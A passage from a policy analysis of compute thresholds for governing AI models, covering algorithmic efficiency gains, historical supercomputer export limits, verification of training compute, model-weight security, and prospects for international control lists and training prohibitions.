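| 6 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 16 | 6 × 10^23 | 10 months |

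At a rate of 3.5, by November 2026 a developer could match the models that BIS had wanted to control with a training run the size of the EU's threshold. At 6, the run would be about a tenth the size of the one Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. At 16, it would be slightly smaller than the run for Llama 3 8B, a model that fits on a good laptop. At 1, the bottom of Ho and colleagues' range, the compute needed would not have fallen at all, but the GPT-5 result makes that rate very hard to believe.

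There is a serious case that the table overstates the drift for small developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that many measured savings depend on scale. Some methods help little in a small run but a great deal in a large one, and the compute behind notable models grew about fourfold a year while researchers were measuring progress. If so, the savings are available mainly to developers who already train very large models, and a group limited to 10^24 operations might be further from the abilities of January 2025 than a single r implies. Ho and colleagues raise the same possibility but lacked the data to test it.

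Evidence from published models points the other way. Epoch AI's review of 2025 found that frontier abilities were likely to be available in less than a year in open models that run on a personal computer. Some of those models got their abilities through distillation, but that doesn't make the abilities any easier for a government to restrict.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which argues for governing AI through compute, warned that progress in hardware and software would weaken many compute-based measures over time. Better methods reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given capability, and cheaper chips add to the effect by lowering the cost of each operation.

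### Ordinary models above the line

Training runs have also grown, so a fixed threshold covers more models each year. Epoch AI's public list, which runs to mid-2025, contains 33 models that it believes took at least 10^25 operations. Another 22 were too close to that figure or too poorly documented to rule out. Only two of the 33 had estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, whose figure is speculative. Epoch rates its estimates as precise for only nine models on the list, so the number of models above a given threshold is uncertain.

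Two forecasts show the number of models above compute thresholds growing at an accelerating rate. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects 81 models above 10^26 and 165 above 10^25 by the end of 2028, with a range of 103 to 306 for the latter. The two forecasts define a model differently, and Epoch leaves out post-trained variants, which some laws would count separately.

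The purpose of the threshold determines whether covering these models is a mistake. A model trained with 10^26 operations in November 2026 is almost certainly more capable than one trained with the same compute in January 2025, so if the earlier model was dangerous, the later one is too. But by then many companies, including some outside the control, may offer equally good models. A licence requirement would then cost exporters sales while withholding little from buyers, which was BIS's reason for not controlling models below 10^26 operations. A law that requires testing instead burdens officials, who must supervise dozens of similar models with the staff they had for a few.

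Raising the threshold to keep up with the largest training runs takes ordinary models off the list but also misses more of the small, efficient ones. Lowering it to follow a fixed capability catches more of the efficient models but also adds ordinary ones. Epoch's median forecast assumes that the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, or about 17-fold over 1.84 years. If 10^26 matched the largest runs in January 2025, the threshold would have to rise to about 1.7 × 10^27 by November 2026 to keep up with them. To follow a fixed capability, it would have to fall to 3.7 × 10^24 if the compute needed for that capability fell 6-fold a year (r = 6). The first figure is about 450 times the second, so a single threshold cannot do both.

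Several proposals would make the adjustment more systematic. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, would have an expert panel revise the limit regularly, lowering it when a model matched earlier performance on a broad set of tests with less compute. Heim and Koessler are interested in "effective compute", which multiplies the number of operations by the efficiency of the methods, so that 10^25 operations with a method ten times as efficient would count as 10^26. Both proposals need a reliable estimate of the efficiency gain, and the published estimates of r range from almost nothing to 60. Both would also lower the limit towards runs that many more organisations can afford. Barnett's plan for halting frontier AI development goes further and restricts research that makes training more efficient, because otherwise a single consumer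 chip might eventually be enough to train a dangerous model.

### The computer export limits of the 1990s

The United States has already tried to control a fast-improving technology with a fixed threshold for computing speed. During and after the Cold War, it restricted exports of powerful computers because foreign militaries could use them to design nuclear weapons, break codes and simulate aircraft. Its measure of performance, millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), was adjusted for the length of the numbers each machine processed, much as TPP is for chips today. Until early 1994, any machine above 195 MTOPS counted as a supercomputer. The government then raised the threshold to 1,500 MTOPS.

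In January 1996 the Clinton administration replaced this with four tiers of countries. The third tier included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. Without a licence, companies could sell computers of up to 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers there and up to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers. Within a year, reports emerged that Russian nuclear weapons laboratories had obtained American computers, and in 1997 Congress required exporters to notify the government before selling these countries anything above 2,000 MTOPS.

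Ordinary computers soon caught up. In 1999 Apple advertised its new Power Mac G4, a desktop machine, with pictures of tanks and the boast that the government classed it as a weapon. Presidents Clinton and Bush kept raising the limits:

| Announced | Limit for military buyers in the third tier (MTOPS) | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995, in force January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
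| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The limit for military buyers rose 95-fold in six years, with most of the increase in the last two. Each change lifted controls on computers that had become common, but left open what a foreign weapons laboratory could do with a computer just below the new limit.

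In 1998 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, found that the main study behind the 1996 limits lacked the evidence to show that exports of the machines could not be controlled, and that officials had not assessed how countries of concern would use them. In August 2002 it found that the administration had raised the limit to 190,000 without examining all the military uses of computers between the old and new limits, or the effect on national security. BIS left a similar gap in its analysis when it chose 10^26 in January 2025.

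The auditors' report of December 2000 was the harshest, calling the system ineffective because it controlled individual machines, while a buyer could link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster that performed above the limit. Changing the limit would not have solved this. The auditors also considered MTOPS outdated and recommended that experts look for other ways to protect national security. In 2006, BIS replaced MTOPS with a measure designed for newer machines but still limited each computer's peak speed.

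## Whether a line on models can be enforced

Officials could work out the figure used in the computer limits of the 1990s from a machine's specifications, but they cannot work out training compute from a finished AI model alone. Its weights file shows how many parameters it has, but not how many tokens it was trained on or how often its developer restarted training. Anyone enforcing a compute line on models must therefore examine training records. They must also stop the weights from being moved without permission, which is difficult because a weights file is much easier to copy than a centrifuge.

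### What an inspector would need to see

The hardware check applied earlier to Llama 3.1 405B amounts to

operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time,

where utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip sustains in practice. An inspector can count the chips in a building, but needs the developer's logs for the rest: which chips worked on this model, for how many hours, at what utilisation, and with numbers of what length.

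Suppose a developer trains a model on 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days. At full speed in 16-bit numbers, the chips would complete about 2.5 × 10^26 operations. Real utilisation might be 30, 40 or 50 percent, which gives 7.4 × 10^25, 9.9 × 10^25 or 1.2 × 10^26. The chips also run twice as fast in 8-bit numbers, so an inspector who does not know the number format could be wrong by another factor of two. An inspector who knows only the chips and the dates therefore cannot tell whether this model is above 10^26 operations.

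With complete logs, two honest people could still disagree about what to count. Say the model has 250 billion parameters and learned from 55 trillion tokens. By the rule of 6 operations per parameter per token, the final pre-training run took 8.25 × 10^25 operations. The logs also show other work:

| Work counted | Operations | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training run | 8.25 × 10^25 | 8.25 × 10^25 |
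| Reinforcement learning and other post-training | 0.8 × 10^25 | 9.05 × 10^25 |
| Steps repeated after hardware faults | 0.25 × 10^25 | 9.3 × 10^25 |
| A first attempt, abandoned after 8 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^26 |

The model crosses the line only if the developer counts the abandoned attempt. Leaving it out is defensible because it contributed nothing to the final weights, but so is including it, because the developer probably learned from the failure how to make the second attempt work.

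Developers also often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. If this developer did so throughout, its chips would perform about 8 operations per parameter per token instead of 6, and the final run alone would take 1.1 × 10^26 operations. The notes to entry 4E091 fixed the figure at 6 and seem to have excluded abandoned runs, so the entry would not have covered this model. Under a law without such notes, the developer would have to choose how to count. Ansari cites a proposal for seven principles of compute accounting, in which Casper and colleagues concede that technical ambiguities of this kind create loopholes.

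Current laws rely on the developer's own compute figure, which regulators have no independent technical way to check. Ansari also found no way to confirm that a developer had disclosed all its relevant training runs. This gap is more serious because regulators can ask for the logs behind a doubtful total, but not for the logs of a run they don't know about.

### Which checks are ready

Two surveys from 2026 rate checks that could replace reliance on what developers say. Ansari grades 20 mechanisms from "currently deployable" to "speculative". *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines ten methods that BIS, exporters or outside auditors could implement within about a year. It focuses on enforcing chip controls, so its ratings do not always cover quite the same thing as Ansari's.

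| Check | What it can show | Ansari's rating | Avellar and Grunewald's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' records | Chips and hours each customer used | Currently deployable | Audits of these records: novel, medium effectiveness |
| Data-centre inspection | Which chips are on the site | Currently deployable | Established, high effectiveness |
| Identity checks on customers | Who is buying or renting chips | Near-term | Established, medium effectiveness |
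| Chip location by signal delay | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term | Novel, high effectiveness |
| Chip registry | Who should hold each chip | Near-term | Not rated |
| Operation counter in the chip | How much computing a chip has done | Needs research and development | Not rated |
| Cryptographic proof of training | That a given process produced a given model | Needs research and development | Not rated |

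Cloud records are the easiest to obtain because providers already keep them for billing. They show how many chips a customer used, for how long and with how much electricity, which supplies two of the four terms in the hardware formula. Researchers have trained software to recognise AI training from such data, with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. According to Ansari, nobody has systematically tested that software against customers who try to mislead it. One provider's records also don't cover computing bought from another provider, or chips that a developer owns and runs itself.

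A registry would give each advanced chip an identity and track it from manufacture to disposal. This is more practical for chips than for most goods, because fewer than two dozen factories could make chips of the relevant generations in 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) contained a partial version. Companies with validated end-user status would have had to report every six months how many advanced chips they had bought, moved and installed at each facility, and how many they had lost, broken or resold. The bureau also wanted some applicants to show how they would prove that chips had stayed in the approved country, and suggested measuring the time a chip takes to respond to a nearby secure server.

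This location check relies on the speed of light. If a chip answers a server's challenge within 10 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Using several servers narrows the area further. Ansari reports an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method does not work while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, because they have to be switched on to answer.

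Inspection has the longest record, though it requires a lot of staff. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly showed inspectors non-working replicas in place of servers that had already left. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should test whether equipment works, in addition to reading its labels. They say BIS is short of money and relies on outdated technology, and they doubt that the $450 million the administration has requested for 2027 would fully close the gap. They propose that private auditors do much of the work, but BIS has no system for accrediting them.

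Most of these checks establish where chips are and who has them, which is what a chip control needs. For a line on models, they give only an upper limit on the computation a site could have used for training. A site with 3,000 H100s at 40 percent utilisation completes about 3.7 × 10^25 operations a year in 16-bit numbers, or twice that in 8-bit numbers. An inspector can therefore conclude, without seeing any code or data, that nobody trained a model with 10^26 operations there within a year. At a site with 100,000 chips, the count rules out almost nothing. Compute thresholds would also be weaker if training spread over many small sites could keep pace with the largest runs, but Ansari considers it unclear whether it could.

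A regulator would need to measure the computing itself to learn how much of a large site's capacity went into one model. The H100 has internal counters that track its operations, but they are meant to help engineers find faults and would not withstand tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop a reliable meter, and that it would take another four years to reach enough of the world's chips. Work that began at the end of 2026 would produce widespread metering between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. A compute threshold that a legislature set in 2025 would mean little by then.

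Some researchers would avoid changing the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records the data entering and leaving a cluster, so that inspectors can later compare the record with what the operator declared. The design is still schematic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a broader aim, compute accounting, in which an operator must show that permitted activities explain all its large-scale computing. If they explain only 70 percent, the operator must account for the rest, so inspectors would not need to find a forbidden run directly. But this works only for chips that inspectors know about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) likewise acknowledges that monitoring chip use cannot cover secret data centres.

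For now, a government could check a cooperative developer's reported training compute fairly well by combining the developer's logs with cloud records and a chip count. It could not reliably prove that an uncooperative developer had stayed below the threshold. Export controls already depend partly on exporters' honesty, and penalties for false statements give large companies a strong reason to comply. Rival governments would need stronger evidence from each other.

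### A file that anyone can copy

Enforcement requires controlling the transfer of model weights as well as measuring training. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, according to Barnett. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection, common in data centres, can transfer that much in about 13 minutes.

Training also produces many copies of a model before any export. A developer runs many instances on different chips at once and regularly saves the weights so that a fault does not destroy weeks of progress. If a government ordered the developer to delete a dangerous model, the developer would have to account for every saved version and show that nobody had made another copy. Barnett calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem" and adds that the developer could keep a secret copy much more easily than an outsider could steal one.

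A single leak of model weights can be permanent. Police who catch the thief can recover a drive, but they cannot establish that it held the only copy. If the thief has posted the weights publicly, thousands of people may have them within days. Revoking a licence, withdrawing the product or repairing the safeguards does not affect those copies.

Anyone who steals a model's weights still needs hardware to run them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that the developer of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open model, recommends running it on 64 or more advanced chips. That would not hinder a state, but it would put a model of this size beyond most individual criminals unless they rented the chips, and a cloud provider might then notice them. Sixty-four of Nvidia's B200 chips have about a fifth of the 12 million TPP at which the November 2026 access rule applies, so the rule would not catch a foreign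 company that rented them to run stolen weights.

The security conditions in the 2025 rule were meant to prevent the first leak. Guards, alarms and windowless server rooms were for intruders, staff vetting was for insiders, and limits on outgoing data were for hackers who had already got into the network. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also wanted operators to have procedures against the seizure of chips, which a host government might attempt, and ways to detect tampering with hardware or software. These precautions were sensible, but BIS abandoned the rule eight months before they were due to apply.

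### Could a developer keep out a state?

In a 2024 report for the research institute RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out five security levels for model weights. Level 5 is meant to withstand the most capable states. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an undated summary of a talk, placed most developers at level 2 or 3 and estimated that reaching level 5 could take five years of research. Companies may have improved their security since then.

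More recent assessments are also pessimistic, though less exact. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that security varied between companies and might be insufficient against sophisticated attackers. It identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. This is only partly reassuring, because a company may not notice a theft that leaves its own copy untouched, and may not announce one it does notice.

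For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) interviewed leaders from industry, government and civil society, then held a workshop to rank what the field should do. They concluded that AI companies face threats from states "that exceed what any single company can address alone". The top-ranked priority was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems. A government needs deterrence most when it doubts that defences will hold. The top ten also included tamper-resistant hardware to hold model weights, which participants said the field still has to design and build. Several of the researchers work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers and could profit from these recommendations. They disclosed this, and RAND had independent reviewers check the work for bias. The ranking is expert opinion and does not measure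 how any company would fare under attack.

Developers have promised to protect model weights better. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists weight protection among the measures common to the published policies of 12 companies, but the promises differ in strength. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's commitment to make theft extremely difficult for non-state attackers, "and eventually state-level actors". The word "eventually" sets no deadline, although the commitment is supposed to take effect once a model is dangerous.

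People may be a weaker point than machines. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly reached Claude Mythos Preview through access Anthropic had given a contractor, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. The group reportedly used the model but is not reported to have taken its weights. Anthropic had restricted the model to selected partners because of its abilities, and that restriction still failed on the day the partner programme launched.

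An export control on weights does little to prevent theft. It can stop a company from selling a copy to a bank in Warsaw, because the company wants to stay in business and a sale leaves contracts and invoices. A foreign intelligence service would steal the weights without applying for a licence. If theft is the main danger, a government would do more by requiring strong security wherever the weights are stored, including in its own country.

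### Why nuclear accounting works differently

The IAEA also has to detect theft and diversion, and it starts from a sum. For a given period at a given plant,

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If a plant began the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, received 200, shipped 150 and ended with 542, 8 kilograms are missing. The IAEA treats that amount as roughly what a state would need for a first bomb. Inspectors weigh and analyse samples to check the operator's figures. They put seals on containers and cameras in storage areas so that they do not have to remeasure everything on each visit. Ansari also lists environmental sampling and satellite imagery among the agency's methods.

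Nuclear material accounting works because removing a kilogram of plutonium from a plant leaves its stock a kilogram short. Copying a weights file leaves the original in place, so the opening and closing stocks still match. A seal on the drive would show that nobody had opened it, but the developer can't keep the weights sealed while running them on thousands of chips to serve its customers. An inspector can confirm that a company has the file, but not that nobody else has a copy.

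Nuclear accounting is less exact than the formula suggests. A large reprocessing plant might handle 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. If measurements are accurate to 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, ten times the amount in the example. Inspectors at such plants therefore depend heavily on seals, cameras and their own presence. They deter diversion by making detection likely, so they do not need to make diversion impossible. Ansari recommends the same standard for AI chips, whose monitoring devices should show evidence of tampering even if a state could defeat them.

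That standard suits chips much better than weights. Chips, like plutonium, are countable and scarce, and a missing one leaves a gap in the records. Compute can be accounted for similarly, because an hour a chip spends on one task is not available for another.

### Watching the training instead

There is a good argument for concentrating enforcement on the stage before the weights exist. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. Such sites need large cooling equipment that is unusual for buildings of their size. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. The supply chain also depends on a few companies. Only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines, three companies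 make the fast memory that AI chips need, and TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all the advanced logic.

Data centres large enough for satellites to detect are also about the size needed to reach the American threshold of 10^26 operations. At 40 percent utilisation, 10,000 H100s take about nine and a half months to complete that many operations in 16-bit numbers. A developer that wanted to finish sooner at one site would need a larger, more conspicuous one. A government could therefore expect to know of most sites capable of such a run, and could ask the owners what they were doing. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. Inspectors could cover that many sites, most of which presumably do no AI training.

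The evidence on detection is thin, since the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open-source analysis. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge this, and add that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Satellite images also cannot show whether the chips inside a building are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Officials who find the building know where to send an inspector, but the inspector still faces the counting problems described above.

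Better training methods will also erode the advantage. On the middle estimates in the previous section, a capability that took 10^26 operations in January 2025 took 10^25 or fewer by November 2026. About 1,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^25 operations in nine and a half months, and a site of that size is hard to distinguish from an ordinary commercial building in satellite images. Governments can still watch the developers of the most capable new models, because large training runs remain visible, but they will find it harder to watch those who reproduce the same abilities two years later.

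Barnett reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. A leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a small cluster to run, so he argues that governments should prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models because they could probably not contain them afterwards. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and his plan goes much further than any export control, but his practical point also applies to milder policies. An export entry for weights applies only when a company wants to export a finished model, and by then many copies of the file may exist. A duty to report large training runs before they begin, like the one in the 2023 executive order, would apply while the chips were still in one place and the developer could still change its plans.

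## Whether suppliers will keep to one list

A government can demand reports on training or refuse an export licence only where its law applies, and a developer elsewhere may offer an equally capable model without conditions. Nuclear suppliers reduced this problem by writing their lists together, but the United States wrote entry 4E091 alone.

### What counts as foreign availability

Under Part 768 of the Export Administration Regulations, a controlled item has foreign availability when the country in question can get an item of comparable quality from a non-American source, in large enough quantities to make the American control ineffective. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 states more generally that one country's controls on widely available items work less well, and that controls shared by several countries work best.

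Under the older Export Administration Act of 1979, the Commerce Department was to drop the licence requirement if it found foreign availability. The president could keep the requirement on national security grounds, but then had to negotiate with the other supplier's government to cut off the supply. If the talks failed, the requirement lapsed after at most 18 months. A government in this position can therefore either bring the other supplier into the control or give the control up.

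Published model weights pass the quantity test more easily than any machine. A foreign toolmaker may build a good lathe but be able to sell only ten a year, whereas one published file can supply every buyer in the world. Buyers can also actually get the file, although the largest models need dozens of advanced chips to run. Comparable quality is therefore the only test that takes much work to apply.

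Note 2 of entry 4E091 made this doctrine automatic. It exempted closed models from control if they took less compute than would be needed to match the best open model, with no Commerce Department finding or negotiation required. It was also broader than the doctrine, because the open model could be American as well as foreign.

### How far open models trail

Estimates of the gap between the best open models and the best closed ones range from about four to eight months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models for the US government, found in May 2026 that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, according to the July commentary on Mondaq. In July CAISI judged another Chinese open model, GLM-5.2, comparable overall to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which it described as about six months older. Epoch AI estimates that open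 models lag by about four months on average, and the UK's AI Security Institute gave a range of four to eight months in December 2025.

Some of the disagreement comes from how evaluators count time. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in early February, and the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 a little over four months later, in mid-June. The six-month figure seems to count up to the date of CAISI's evaluation instead. Results also differ depending on whether evaluators average over many open models or judge only one, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was the best open model only briefly.

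The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. Epoch combines many benchmarks, most of them public, into one score. Developers can tune models to do well on public tests, and if they have, evaluators who keep their questions secret will tend to find a longer lag. The lag can also vary by skill, and there was none on the coding leaderboard that Kimi K3 led in July. None of these figures measures how far open models trail in the abilities that worry governments most, such as attacking a well-defended network.

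The gap between open models and the frontier is also uncertain because it depends on which models count as the frontier. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 only to selected partners, and companies hold other models that they have not released to anyone. Open models are further behind these models than public comparisons suggest.

### What a short lag does to the 2025 exemption

The length of the lag would have determined how many models 4E091 controlled. Suppose that the largest closed training runs grow 4.6-fold a year, the median in Epoch's forecast, and that an open developer needs as much compute to match a closed model as the closed developer used. If open models trail by L months, Note 2 would then release every closed model trained with less than

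largest run ÷ 4.6^(L ÷ 12)

operations, provided that this figure is above 10^26.

| Lag of the best open model | Closed models still controlled: those trained with at least this share of the largest run's compute |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 22% |
| 8 months | 36% |
| 6 months | 47% |
| 4 months | 60% |
| None | 100% |

With a lag of four months, the control covers only models close to the largest in existence, and with no lag it covers nothing until somebody completes a larger run. If CAISI's comparison had set the line, the control would have covered Opus 4.6 from February until Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June. Anthropic had released the stronger Claude Fable 5 about a week before GLM-5.2 came out, so it would already have been selling a better model when Opus 4.6 became free to export.

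This calculation rests on the assumption that open developers use as much compute as closed ones, and some use far less. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model of December 2024, activates 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule its pre-training took

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations,

about a thirtieth of the American threshold. If Chinese developers can match the best American models with, say, 5 × 10^25 operations, the figure in Note 2 stays below 10^26 and the exemption releases nothing. An American company would then need a licence to export the equal of a model that anyone can download.

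Comparing models by compute instead of ability did little harm to the exemption as long as open developers were less efficient than closed ones. Once open developers became more efficient, the exemption would have stopped working in the case it was written for, and BIS would have had to rewrite it.

### Buying time or controlling nothing

Read most charitably, the exemption suits the staged diffusion BIS was aiming for. Once an equally capable open model appears, keeping the control would lose American exporters sales without delaying anyone's access to that capability.

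*The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues that the rule was "largely symbolic" because it exempted open models and closed models no better than them. The rule also extended to models trained abroad, but it would not have covered GLM-5.2, whatever chips Z.ai had used, because that model's weights are public.

The two sides agree that the control could delay the spread of an ability by months but could not prevent it. They disagree about how useful a delay is, which depends on what defenders can do in that time. A few months can be valuable against cyberattacks. A developer can give a new model to the companies that maintain important software, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, so that they can repair flaws before attackers have a model able to find them. The same delay is much less useful against biological weapons, because developing and stockpiling a vaccine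 usually takes longer than that.

Much of the delay would also have happened without the control. Developers of the best closed models rarely sell the weights, which are their main asset, so most buyers abroad would have been waiting for an open model anyway. 4E091 also did not restrict API access, which is one cause of the short lag because a foreign developer can train its own model on an American model's answers.

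The critics make a stronger case that the control could do little by itself. A four-month head start helps only if somebody has arranged to use it, and 4E091 contained no programme for doing so. But it does not follow that every control on weights is futile. If open developers fell two years behind, or stopped publishing their best models, the same rule would withhold a great deal.

### Two main suppliers and many copies

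In one respect an AI list should be easier to agree on than the nuclear lists were, because fewer countries make the goods. Mondaq reports that the United States and China control roughly 90 percent of the computing power used to develop frontier models. Stanford University's AI Index counts 59 notable models from American organisations in 2025, 35 from Chinese ones, and no more than eight from any other country. France's Mistral is the only company outside the two countries that commentators consistently place near the frontier. Fifteen states had to agree on the first nuclear list, but an agreement between the United States and China would cover nearly all the leading AI developers.

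However, the two governments have opposite interests in open weights. The leading American companies sell access to closed models, while Chinese companies have gained users by publishing their models' weights. In mid-2026 Chinese models processed about 61 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. Alibaba's Qwen models had passed one billion downloads and were the basis for about 40 percent of new derivative models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all AI users, but a buyer who is refused an American model clearly has Chinese alternatives.

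Publishing models has also become part of Chinese diplomacy. According to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), President Xi Jinping urged other countries in July to take advantage of open-source AI, and later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. He presented this as an alternative to costly Western systems. The shutdown of Fable 5 in June, which alarmed American allies, made the offer more attractive. A list that restricted published weights would require China to give it up.

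An agreement would also have to cover copies already in circulation. The United Arab Emirates built its K2 Think model on Qwen, and Singapore moved its SEA-LION model to a Qwen base. If either country publishes a powerful derivative, it becomes a supplier without having trained a large model from scratch. Nuclear suppliers deal with resale by making the first buyer promise to pass on the conditions, but someone who downloads a public file makes no such promise to a government.

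The nuclear case does offer one reason for patience. China joined the Zangger Committee in 1997 and the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in 2004, more than 25 years after each group first met. A supplier outside a list may eventually decide that it also has something to lose from uncontrolled sales. But published model weights would keep spreading while the other suppliers waited for it to join.

### Who may change a list, and how quickly

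A shared list for AI would need frequent revision, and bodies that revise lists by agreement are slow. The Zangger Committee needs consensus among its 39 members for every change. Its summary lists no clarifications issued between March 2000 and February 2008, and the 2008 changes included a technical amendment that members had agreed on 20 months earlier, in June 2006. The Committee adopted faster procedures in 2007, but they still depend on consensus. With a 20-month delay in publishing agreed changes, an AI list would always describe obsolete models if the open models of June can match the closed models of February.

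The most obvious place to list AI models is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 governments that has kept common lists of arms and dual-use goods since 1996. Its December 2024 lists include computers and many kinds of software but have no entry for model weights. Russia is a member and can block any change, while China, the second-largest supplier, is not a member. The lists also exempt software in the public domain, so an entry for weights would probably not cover open models unless members changed that exemption.

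Wassenaar's closest precedent is discouraging. In 2013 its members agreed to control systems for creating and delivering "intrusion software", which evades a computer's defences to extract data or change how a program runs. They wanted to stop the sale of surveillance tools to repressive governments. When BIS proposed an American version in 2015, security researchers objected that it would also restrict the tools and information they exchange to repair flaws. The members narrowed the text in 2017, and BIS did not publish its rule until October 2021. An entry for AI models that can attack networks would face the same difficulty, since defenders want those models too.

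Section 4817 of the US Export Control Reform Act, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invoked against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, also requires the Secretary of State to propose adding technologies identified under the section to the relevant international control lists. Lutnick's letter did not identify a class of models that the State Department could propose.

Governments that cannot get consensus can still adopt matching controls. In September 2024 BIS imposed controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking technology, and let exporters ship without a licence to countries that had adopted equivalent controls. The partners did not need Russia's consent. A similar arrangement for model weights could bring in France and the United Kingdom within months, but it would still leave out China.

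A country can set export controls fastest by acting alone. The Bureau of Industry and Security consulted the defence, energy and state departments and the intelligence agencies before it issued its 2025 rule, but it did not need any foreign government's agreement. That rule and the chip rule of November 2026 both took effect before the public could comment.

BIS imposed the control quickly but was slow to remove it. According to Mondaq, BIS sent a draft replacement for the 2025 rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March. The Government Accountability Office found in May that the 2025 announcement that the rule would not be enforced was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. Because 4E091 was still in the regulations but not enforced, another government asked to copy the American list would reasonably have been unsure whether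 to include it.

The European Union's procedure lies between the two. When the European Commission changes the AI Act's threshold by a delegated act, the European Parliament and the member states' governments have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite this power as a model for an international regime because it lets officials revise a technical figure without a new law.

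The AI Act also reduces the need for agreement among suppliers. Its duties apply to any company that offers a model in the Union, wherever the company is based, and open models that pose systemic risk are not exempt. Z.ai and Anthropic therefore face the same threshold. But the law covers only the European market, so a Chinese company that stays out of it can release a model without meeting these duties, and Europeans can still download the file.

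### Proposed prohibitions, from 10^24 to 10^27 operations

Several researchers have drafted international agreements that would prohibit some training runs outright and bind every supplier from the start. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals. Four focus on verification and specify no threshold, while the other four would set very different thresholds.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). In *A Narrow Path* (2025), Miotti and colleagues propose preventing anyone from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) for 20 years. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), would prevent both superintelligence and AI that matches people in every area, but keep powerful AI tools. Al Ramiah and colleagues designed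 a "pause button" for large training runs.

| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Licence or monitoring above | Limits on computing clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24; 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | No figure | No figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | Licence above 10^17 operations per second; prohibition above 10^19 |
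| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | Licence above 10^18 operations per second; prohibition above 10^20 |

The thousandfold range mostly reflects different aims. Llama 3.1 405B used 38 times as much compute as Scher and colleagues would allow, so under their agreement nobody could train another model on that scale. The low limit fits their aim of stopping progress well before it becomes dangerous, and it leaves a margin for training methods that get more out of the same compute. Their separate limit on post-training would keep developers from improving an existing model with little compute.

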